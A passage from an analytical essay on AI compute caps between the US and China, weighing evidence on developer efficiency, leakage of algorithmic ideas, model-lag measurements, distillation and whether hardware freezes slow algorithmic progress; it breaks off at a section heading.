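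Dividing an effect on the log-odds by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to match the score of a developer in the last. This estimate is probably rough, because the whole gain appears by the middle period.

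Developers differed in efficiency by as much as 61 times. This figure compares the most efficient companies with a group of small developers, many of them non-profits, rather than with their main competitors. The same conversion gives the following multiples for all ten named developers.

| Developer | Country | Efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | US | 61 |
| Microsoft | US | 60 |
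| 01.AI | China | 23 |
| xAI | US | 13 |
| OpenAI | US | 10 |
| Anthropic | US | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 7 |
| Google | US | 6 |
| Meta | US | 5 |
| DeepSeek | China | 2 |

Chinese and American companies are mixed together in the table, which shows no national lead in methods during these years. 01.AI is well ahead of Google and Meta, and Nvidia's advantage over Meta is larger than its advantage over Alibaba. The estimates for xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are too imprecise to distinguish from those for the small developers, so the table provides very little evidence about the private methods of some of the most important companies.

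Models from the same developer also differed a great deal. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this variation is specialisation, since a company may build a model for something other than answering test questions, and some is probably luck. A rival government that saw one unusually good model would struggle to tell whether it came from a lasting secret or a lucky training run.

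Compute mattered most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues calculated how much each term contributed to the scores of the top models from the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of the first score and 88% of the second. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which added 2.9 to the log-odds. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

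### What the regression can identify

A regression like this can show that Nvidia's models keep scoring higher than their compute would predict, but not why. A secret training method would raise the developer effect, but so would better data, more careful engineering or tuning for the test. The regression can also assign a secret method's gains to the wrong term. If several companies separately discover a method in the same year and none publishes it, the gain counts as shared progress. If one company has a breakthrough halfway through the period, much of the gain goes into the model effects, because the developer effect is a single average over two and a half years. For the same reason, the results don't show how long any advantage lasted, which is what two states considering a treaty would most need to know.

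The equation also assumes that an efficient developer gains the same multiple at every run size. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the effect of compute had grown over time, as it might if companies were finding many scale-dependent innovations. The estimated effect did grow, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change.

The data also have problems. The leading companies don't disclose how much compute they use, so the study relies on an outside website's estimates for 16 models, including some of the most important ones. Hundreds of the other models are adaptations of a much smaller set of base models, so the count of 809 overstates the independent evidence. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no figures for the compute this takes. Reasoning models have since become standard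 at the frontier. Adding the ten back made compute less dominant at the frontier, though still the largest factor.

### Would compute still dominate under a cap?

Mertens and colleagues concluded that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute, which seems to count against a lead built on private methods. But they studied a period in which the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold, and a cap would remove most of that variation.

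In their equation, compute contributes 0.79 × log₁₀ of the compute ratio to the difference between two models. For a ratio of 5,000, that is 2.9. When they dropped the outside website's estimates, the best late model became DeepSeek-V3, which used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and the contribution fell to 1.5. For two states with hardware at 9 to 1 it would be 0.75, and for two with equal hardware it would be zero. The contribution shrinks because the gap in compute shrinks, not because compute becomes less useful. A tenfold advantage in methods adds 0.79 at any compute ratio, enough to outweigh a ninefold disadvantage in chips.

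The 80% to 90% share therefore doesn't apply to a world with a cap. Methods and data would explain the whole difference between two states with equal hardware, but that difference could still be very small if their methods were almost the same.

Even without a cap, compute's share of the improvement depends on which models go into the regression. Among the larger half of the major companies' models, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, while shared progress added 0.80. With those figures, compute contributed about twice as much as shared progress to the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compared with about four times as much using the full sample.

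The study comes closest to testing a cap when it compares models with nearly the same score. Google's Flan-UL2 scored about 17% after allowing for guessing, using 10^23.1 operations. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18% with 10^21.4, about a fiftieth as many. Shared progress and developer effects contributed almost equally to this reduction. If small developers' models are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold. On a test of competition mathematics, where companies may have made a special effort, the gain from shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between one developer's efficient and inefficient models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. A state that concentrated on one military use of AI might open a similarly wide gap in that area without being far ahead overall.

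These results suggest that private methods make the most difference among small models, the only kind a very strict cap would allow. The evidence is weak, because although developers with larger models tended to be less efficient, the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Most caps would also be much looser. A per-run ceiling of 10^26 operations would allow a run about 800 times the size of Flan-UL2's, and freezing national stocks at present levels would allow much larger ones. Under either treaty, states would train models at sizes where the study has few examples and relies heavily on estimates.

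### Data and distillation

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their developer effects include high-quality datasets and teacher models. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The weaker model may then look extremely efficient because the calculation leaves out the compute that went into its teacher.

This probably explains much of the largest effects. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the result with the original as its teacher. The 10^21.4 operations cover only the retraining. Microsoft's Phi series, its best-known small models of the period, was trained partly on text generated by larger models. These two companies are at the top of the table, and some of what looks like a 60-fold advantage in method may be compute that went into other models. Under a cap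 on national stocks, a state without access to anyone else's models would have to train the teacher on its own limited chips.

Distillation is unlikely to be the only reason Chinese AI companies keep up. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that it clearly helps them, but that several other factors matter at least as much, including their engineers' inventiveness.

An advantage in data could also last longer than an advantage in algorithms. An engineer who changes jobs can remember a few lines of code but not a dataset of trillions of words, so a rival has to copy the files or build its own. Whether a rival's lead comes from data or algorithms matters little to a state worried about falling behind. But a state that keeps its data secret can still lose part of its advantage, because a rival that can use the finished model can train its own model on the answers.

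## The case that leaking ideas restore parity

Training a model on a rival's answers is one of many ways to copy its progress. People who expect leaks to restore parity think that nearly every advantage in methods leaks within months, mainly because copying an idea takes far fewer resources than finding it. Suppose a company uses 50 units of compute to test ten training methods, 5 units each, and one works. A rival that hears which one worked can test it with 5 units. Even a rival that hears no details learns that the problem has a solution, so it knows where to put its researchers. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, but DeepSeek still produced a similar model four months later.

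On this view, secrecy preserves a lead for a few months at most. The leader stays ahead only by finding new methods, and each starts to leak once it is in use.

### If ideas equalise, chips decide

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028. Some readers thought this underrated China's researchers. The group's reply, *Why America Wins* (2025), argues that "algorithmic secrets are leaky", so neither country could build a large lead in methods. A company can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it, reading the papers and technical descriptions that come with it, or hiring the people who built it. The group thinks this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

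The forecasters expected both governments to tighten security, but not enough to stop the leaks by 2028, because strict security also slows research. If a government moved its researchers to a military base and took away their phones, many would quit. Aschenbrenner would answer that only dozens of people need to know the details of a breakthrough, so the strictest rules could apply to very few. Nobody has tried either arrangement at a leading AI company. A compute cap would make governments more willing to accept slower research and the loss of some researchers in exchange for security, since they would compete mainly on methods. Fewer ideas may therefore leak under a treaty than have leaked in the past few years.

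Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen, and that Chinese models were no more efficient with compute than American ones.

Both pieces conclude that chips determine who wins the race. Alexander put the American advantage in compute at about ten to one and thought this gave the US a lead of one to two years. The AI Futures Project estimated that the US had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one, but expected a much shorter lead because it compared single projects instead of countries. If China pooled two thirds of its chips, it would have 10% of the world's compute in one place, while the largest American company might have 15% to 20%,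 only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

The group also considered whether China could make up for this with more researchers. In its own model of a future where AI multiplies the research workforce a thousandfold, research goes only 25 times faster because the compute available for testing new ideas doesn't grow with the workforce. The group concluded that having two to four times as many people would hardly matter. That conclusion seems hasty, because if research speed rises as a constant power of the workforce, the same figures imply that four times as many researchers would work up to 1.9 times as fast. Parrack expects a leading US lab to gain no more than that from its extra compute. A better reply, from the group's own premises, is that the Americans would copy whatever the extra researchers found.

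Whether leaking ideas restore parity under a compute cap depends on the hardware ratio the treaty sets. If ideas spread quickly and both states have equal hardware, the states end up close to parity. If the treaty freezes hardware at nine to one, leaks prevent differences in methods from widening the gap, but they also prevent the smaller state from closing it with better methods of its own.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

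If the argument is right, Chinese models should stay within months of American ones, and several organisations have measured the gap. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. For each day since 2023, it measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) used a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same for a model from another Chinese company.

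| Source | Chinese model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Best on each day since 2023 | Capabilities index | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All fields | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks | 4 |

The lags for GLM-5.2 are the times between its release in June and those of the American models that CAISI found similar.

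The Chinese company Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a US think tank, gives K3's score on Epoch AI's index as 158. In Epoch's data from May, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 157.7 in early March and GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 on 23 April. K3 came out more than four months after GPT-5.4 Pro, the American model it equalled. But Epoch measures the lag from the day the best American model moved more than a point above K3's score, which puts K3 less than three months behind.

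Estimates from November are longer. In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months.

### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of benchmarks matters most. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier, not eight. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some private ones, which developers couldn't have tuned their models to. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Over all the tests, CAISI's ratings imply that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, a gap too large to show on tests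 where both models score near 100%.

Kimi K3 caused the same confusion on a larger scale. The day after its release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) reported that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 came first in a ranking of models that build web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published.

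K3 was weaker still at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. A government that cared mainly about cyber operations would have had little reason to believe the American lead was gone.

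Gaps expressed as percentages are harder to interpret. The 2.7% in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any predicted result. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

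Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, also publishes the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it fell from 10–15% over the previous year to 6% in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%. These figures suggest that the models' scores on these tests converged, but converting the gap into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising.

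Most of these comparisons also cover only released models. If an American company spends four months testing a finished model and a Chinese company spends one, the public record makes the American lead look three months shorter than it is. Parrack notes that OpenAI has cancelled a release. A state under a cap could keep its best military models secret indefinitely, and its rival would have no public scores for them.

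Release dates add noise to the measured lag, which is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one. Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months was the time from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat it. Epoch averages the lag over every day, which is more informative than measuring it on launch days, when the press pays most attention. Its scores also change between versions of the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in the data to December 2025 and 146.5 in the May data, a difference of about a month and a half at the frontier's recent pace.

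### What the lag would be with hardware frozen

A lag of four to eight months fits the view that ideas leak, but leaks may not be the only reason the lag is so short. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help Chinese researchers get from American models. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. We can't infer that from today's lag, and we can't infer the lag under a hardware freeze from it either.

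While hardware is improving, a company that uses year-old methods on this year's chips will produce models that look less than a year behind. If hardware and efficiency have both been tripling every year, an eight-month lag between models corresponds to a 4.3-fold gap in effective compute, which would take 16 months to close under a freeze. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, the gap is 9.7-fold and would take about 12 months to close. So a freeze could lengthen the lag by half or double it, even if neither side got better or worse at keeping secrets.

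How much of the gap comes from methods depends on which hardware ratio is relevant. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Dividing the total gap by 3.5 leaves a gap in methods of 1.2 times if efficiency triples each year and 2.8 times if it grows tenfold. A follower that copied every method two to five months late would be behind by about that much. With the national ratio of nine to one, hardware would account for almost all of the gap or more than all of it, so Chinese methods would have to be about as good as American ones or better.

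This supports the AI Futures Project and Alexander, since on these assumptions a treaty with equal hardware would leave the leader only 1.2 to 2.8 times ahead. But distillation would produce the same pattern, because it makes the copier's own methods look better than they are. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering from distillation. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with its models through fake accounts. If American companies stopped this, the lag could be longer than the calculation suggests. Ahmed expects the lag to grow, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

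In *America First*, mtslive thinks it plausible that slowing American AI would also slow open-weight models elsewhere, because they borrow from American ones. In that case, China would not simply use the pause to catch up. Parrack argues, less reassuringly, that the lead is "functionally illusory" because a rival could steal a finished model and close most of the gap overnight. The two states would then have equally good models on the day of the theft, though the state with more chips could still run more copies.

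### A limit on the gap

If the follower always copies the leader's ideas after the same delay, leaks stop the leader's advantage from growing but don't eliminate it. Whether the two governments would call this parity depends on how large the gap is and how much it varies.

The gap has changed a good deal. SCSP reads it off Epoch's chart as about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5. The increase from 3 to 9 points equals about five months of progress at the frontier. Two governments that signed a treaty in January 2025 because their models were nearly equal would have seen the gap triple by November. Some of that change came from hardware that a cap would have frozen, but the government falling behind would have struggled to tell how much.

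Copying also helps a state with little compute more, in proportion to its stock, because it can skip failed experiments. In the example of the ten methods, a copier saves 45 units, which is nearly half the stock of a state with 100 units but only a twentieth of the stock of a state with 900. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. For companies with so much less to spend, copying is one of the few affordable ways to keep up.

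Once a method works, however, it is worth more to the state with more chips. A method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient gives the larger state the equivalent of 450 more units and the smaller state 50. American companies do copy Chinese ones. According to mtslive, Chinese companies pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen models to train one of its own models.

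American researchers can probably also copy Chinese ideas faster than Chinese researchers can copy American ones. Epoch AI notes that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. American researchers can download a Chinese model and study its design the day it comes out, whereas Chinese researchers have to infer how a closed American model works from its answers. If this continued under a treaty with equal hardware, the United States would keep a lead of a few months from its own discoveries and could use China's almost immediately. China could remove that advantage by closing its models, and a cap would give it a stronger reason to do so.

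## The case that capping hardware also slows algorithms

The arguments for a lasting lead and for parity through leaks both depend on algorithms continuing to improve after compute is frozen. A third view is that this progress would slow, because finding and using better algorithms takes chips. Neither side could then get far beyond where it started.

Slower algorithmic progress makes a secret less valuable. A seven-month lead in methods is equivalent to 1.9 times the compute if efficiency triples each year, but only 1.3 times if it grows 1.5-fold. Slower progress also makes a hardware disadvantage last longer. If its rival has nine times the compute, the smaller state would need almost five and a half years to reach the rival's starting level at the slower rate, compared with two years at the faster one.

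### Where past gains came from

The main evidence for this view comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared Transformers with LSTMs. Other researchers had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's group was trying to find out which inventions were responsible.

The researchers began with an ablation study. They trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient. The two largest gains, both about 1.9 times, came from a better rule for adjusting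 the parameters and from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range.

Multiplying such gains together overstates their joint effect. When the group reversed four changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.3, although the separate results predicted a factor of 3.4. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. The changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total, and they estimated from the literature that other innovations added less than another tenfold, which left a factor of more than 200 in the supposed gain unexplained.

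They then trained LSTMs, older Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. The two Transformer curves were almost parallel, so the later refinements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM's curve was flatter, so the modern Transformer's advantage over it grew with scale. In the November 2025 version of the paper, that advantage rose from 6.3 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, and in the current revision it rises from 7.9 to 29 times.

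The other scale-dependent innovation was a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the data they used. The old and new rules work about equally well at 10^20 operations, but at 2 × 10^23 the new one reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold.

The revised paper extrapolates to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its figure for a frontier run in 2023. At that scale, it estimates a 352-fold gain from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the new rule and 2.6-fold from everything else, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the new rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The first version also extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 operations, for 2025, and got a 21,400-fold gain.

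That is a very long extrapolation. The two measured points are a factor of 30 apart in compute, and 10^23 is more than three million times beyond the higher one. The figures of 6.3 and 26 imply that the advantage grows as compute to the power 0.42, so it would grow another 520-fold by 10^23. If the exponent were a quarter smaller, it would grow 110-fold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their multipliers are sensitive to this exponent, and that few people have looked for the best way to train large LSTMs. Their study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important. The direction of the result seems much more certain than its size.

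### Progress at a fixed size

If a method's advantage grows with the size of the training run, some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from using an old method in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year with more compute. The developer's efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also lists scale dependence as a weakness of effective compute.

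Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to compare training runs that grew with the frontier with runs held at 10^18 operations. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold (3.5-fold a year) in the growing runs, but only 155-fold (1.9-fold a year) in the fixed-size runs. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so a state that had already made the switch would have seen much slower progress.

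The true difference could be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One puts it at 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other at 20-fold at 10^20. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a small model that almost never succeeds at a task gives the training almost nothing to reward, but no one has measured this cleanly.

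Other methods help small training runs more than large ones. Filtering out poor training data, for example, seems to help small runs and may do nothing for very large ones. A state with less hardware would gain more from methods like these.

Forethought also warns against assuming that progress at a fixed size will always be slow. Larger runs may make new kinds of methods worthwhile, and researchers have had little time to explore those that work at today's sizes. After a freeze at present levels, they would still have these new methods to explore, which was not the case for runs at 10^18 operations. The historical figure of 155 may therefore be a poor guide to the first years of a treaty.

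### Inventions that took little compute

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute researchers used to develop new methods. He listed 36 training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found the paper that introduced each. Where a paper gave enough detail, he added up the operations used in all its experiments and recorded the hardware. The experiments in the original Transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips.

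Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap. Limiting each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting each project to eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations used almost no operations, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only brief tests. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. One method of spreading a model's memory across processors used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

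Eight H100s is a very strict limit. Huawei's Horinger site alone has the equivalent of about 10,000 times as many, so an agreement that froze national stocks near today's levels would leave enough compute to run every experiment in the catalogue many times over. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably don't slow it much in China.

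However, among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in this group would take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. Horinger could supply that many operations in about nine hours. The growth may also reflect the supply of hardware more than the need for it, since researchers with more hardware tended to run larger experiments.

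The catalogue understates how much compute research takes, because it includes only the experiments that researchers published, not the failures, and mostly leaves out later tests of whether a method still works in a large run. Barnett regards his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on what they needed, since they could have managed with less. He also counts every innovation equally, although a cap that blocked half of them could have prevented much more or much less than half of the total gain.

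### Finding a method and profiting from it

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable algorithmic advances, which account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Chip restrictions should therefore slow progress but not stop it.

His argument draws on a study he worked on, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* examines whether language models would keep improving if compute were frozen, and divides methods into those that help at every scale and those whose main benefits appear only with more compute. In a model with 165 million parameters, three methods of the first kind together made training 3.5 times as efficient. For the second kind, it estimates gains, mostly from published results, of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer,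 about 7 times for mixture-of-experts and 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, in which a model compares each word with only some of the earlier ones.

A reply to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on the forum LessWrong points out that researchers first developed the largest of these advances in tiny experiments. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention (a way of saving memory) all date from work at around 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of a frontier run. The reply also criticises the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, which tested only one method thought to need scale, multi-query attention. That method makes finished models more efficient to run, but they measured its effect on training loss, so a poor result in a small model doesn't show that it needs scale.

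Both criticisms seem right, and the first fits Barnett's catalogue. But inventing a method is different from getting its full benefit. Suppose governments had capped training runs at 10^20 operations in 2016. Researchers could still have invented the Transformer, which needed less than half of that, and got a gain of perhaps 20 to 50 times from it. They could not have used it at 10^23, where Gundlach and colleagues think the gain is several hundred times, and they might never have learned that it could be so large. Barnett's evidence is about invention and Gundlach's is mostly about benefit, so a cap could leave invention almost untouched and still take away most of the benefit.

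It is less clear how much a cap would slow validation. Someone has to risk a large run on a method that has only worked in small ones, and a method that looks mediocre at first may never be tested at scale. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to hinder discovery for this reason. The LessWrong reply argues that researchers can often extrapolate from small runs instead, and another comment notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. A third commenter doubts that OpenAI foresaw how disappointing GPT-4.5 would be. A cap on run size would mostly delay the use of good ideas if extrapolation works well, but if it works badly, each side might have good methods that it could not recognise.

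### Replacing chips with researchers

A state that couldn't add chips could hire more people. Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

speed of progress = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Compute and labour both start at 1, and the two coefficients of ½ weight them equally. The substitution parameter ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labour, so adding researchers can raise speed without limit. If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, labour^ρ approaches zero as labour grows, so speed can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, that ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times the original speed. For ρ = −0.5, it is 2^2, or 4 times.

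The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same chips.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The exact value of ρ hardly matters when the researchers are human, because no government could increase their number a thousandfold, and a tenfold increase makes research only two or three times as fast. The ceiling becomes important if AI systems can do the work of researchers.

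No one has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, with American manufacturing at about −0.4. Forethought argues in its note on bottlenecks that AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Unlike factories, AI researchers can test ideas at a smaller scale, and they can also stop failing experiments early. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the one attempt to measure substitution in AI research directly was inconclusive.

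The same note argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute, and that this number can grow under a freeze. If training becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic would answer that only experiments close to frontier size are informative, and a freeze would hold their number constant. Forethought replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow. Josephson thinks Forethought overlooks how large "small" experiments have become at the leading companies, where they may use hundreds of H100s.

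### How much a freeze might slow progress

Experiments take up most of the compute used to develop models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. They also use a model from growth economics in which new ideas get harder to find, so research effort must keep growing to sustain a steady rate of progress. In that model, the long-run growth rate of efficiency is proportional to that of research effort.

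This allows a rough estimate of a freeze's effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at leading labs have been growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Using the 2.5-fold midpoint for staff, equal weights and ρ = 0, research effort has been growing by √(2.5 × 3.3), or about 2.9-fold a year. If the chip stock stopped growing and hiring continued, research effort would grow by √2.5, or about 1.6-fold a year. Efficiency gains of threefold a year would eventually fall to 1.6-fold, and gains of tenfold to 2.7-fold. A negative ρ would reduce them further. The slowdown would take time to appear, and AI systems that added to the research workforce could cancel it.

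If the number of researchers also stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If neither side learned from the other, the ratio between their methods' efficiency would then settle at a level that depends on their research effort, instead of growing without limit. With the figures above, that level is roughly the ratio of their effort. If two states had equal chips but one had twice as many researchers, its methods would end up about 1.4 times as efficient. With a 9 to 1 ratio in chips and equal numbers of researchers, the better-equipped state's methods would end up about three times as efficient if ρ = 0 and four times if ρ = −0.5.

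The third view is therefore a good argument for parity if the treaty gives both sides the same hardware. If the treaty freezes a large hardware advantage and ideas don't leak between the two sides, the leader's advantage in effective compute could grow from 9 to 1 towards 27 or 36 to 1, even while progress slowed on both sides.

Researchers would also adapt to a cap. Cunningham and colleagues leave open how much the need for experimental compute would slow researchers who could switch to methods that work at small scale. Barnett expects people who are short of compute to run smaller experiments, abandon poor ones sooner and look for different kinds of innovation. DeepSeek's work under export controls partly supports this. Its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on better chips and performed no better. But mixture-of-experts,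 one of the main methods behind V3, works best at scale, and DeepSeek still had thousands of chips. Its record shows that scarcity can direct researchers towards efficiency, but not that they could do without large runs.

### Which caps slow which methods

A per-run ceiling would mainly affect scale-dependent innovations. Once runs stopped growing, methods like the Transformer would stop becoming more valuable, and researchers couldn't test methods that only work above the limit. Forethought's note on scale-dependent algorithms concludes that a firm ceiling would hold back capabilities for longer than people had assumed. The ceiling would do little to slow methods that reduce compute by the same factor at every scale. A comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that research uses a lot of compute, but in many small runs rather than a few big ones. A common ceiling would therefore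 equalise the benefit from large-scale methods, but the state with more chips could do more small runs and would keep an advantage in searching for small-scale methods.

A freeze on national chip stocks would slow both kinds of progress, but not immediately. A state that used a tenth of its chips for three months on its largest run could later train with 20 times the compute by using half of them for a year. The compute used in frontier runs has been growing about 4.2-fold a year, so this would allow roughly two more years of growth at that rate. Only after that would the freeze limit the benefit from scale-dependent innovations. It would constrain small experiments gradually, as new ideas became harder to find, and sooner if the state moved chips from them to larger runs.

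A cap on research compute would limit experiments most directly, but it would have to be severe to slow progress much. The guess in the LessWrong reply is that cutting compute to a fifth, with the same human researchers, would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress. Any cap would have the least effect on the quarter of Barnett's innovations that needed almost no operations. A state that lost eight of every nine chips would still have far more compute than it needed to test them.

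A state that left the treaty could still use scale-dependent innovations that the ceiling had suppressed. Suppose a method gave no advantage at the ceiling, but above it the advantage grew with compute as the Transformer's did over the LSTM's. In a training run ten times larger, the method would multiply effective compute by 10^0.42, or 2.6, so the state's effective compute would rise 26-fold instead of tenfold.

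## How fast algorithms improve for leaders and for followers

All three views depend on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates vary widely. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected the main estimates and found that their error bars ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from poor data, and some comes from measuring different things. The compute needed to match an existing model seems to fall faster than methods improve at the frontier.

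### Two ways to measure it

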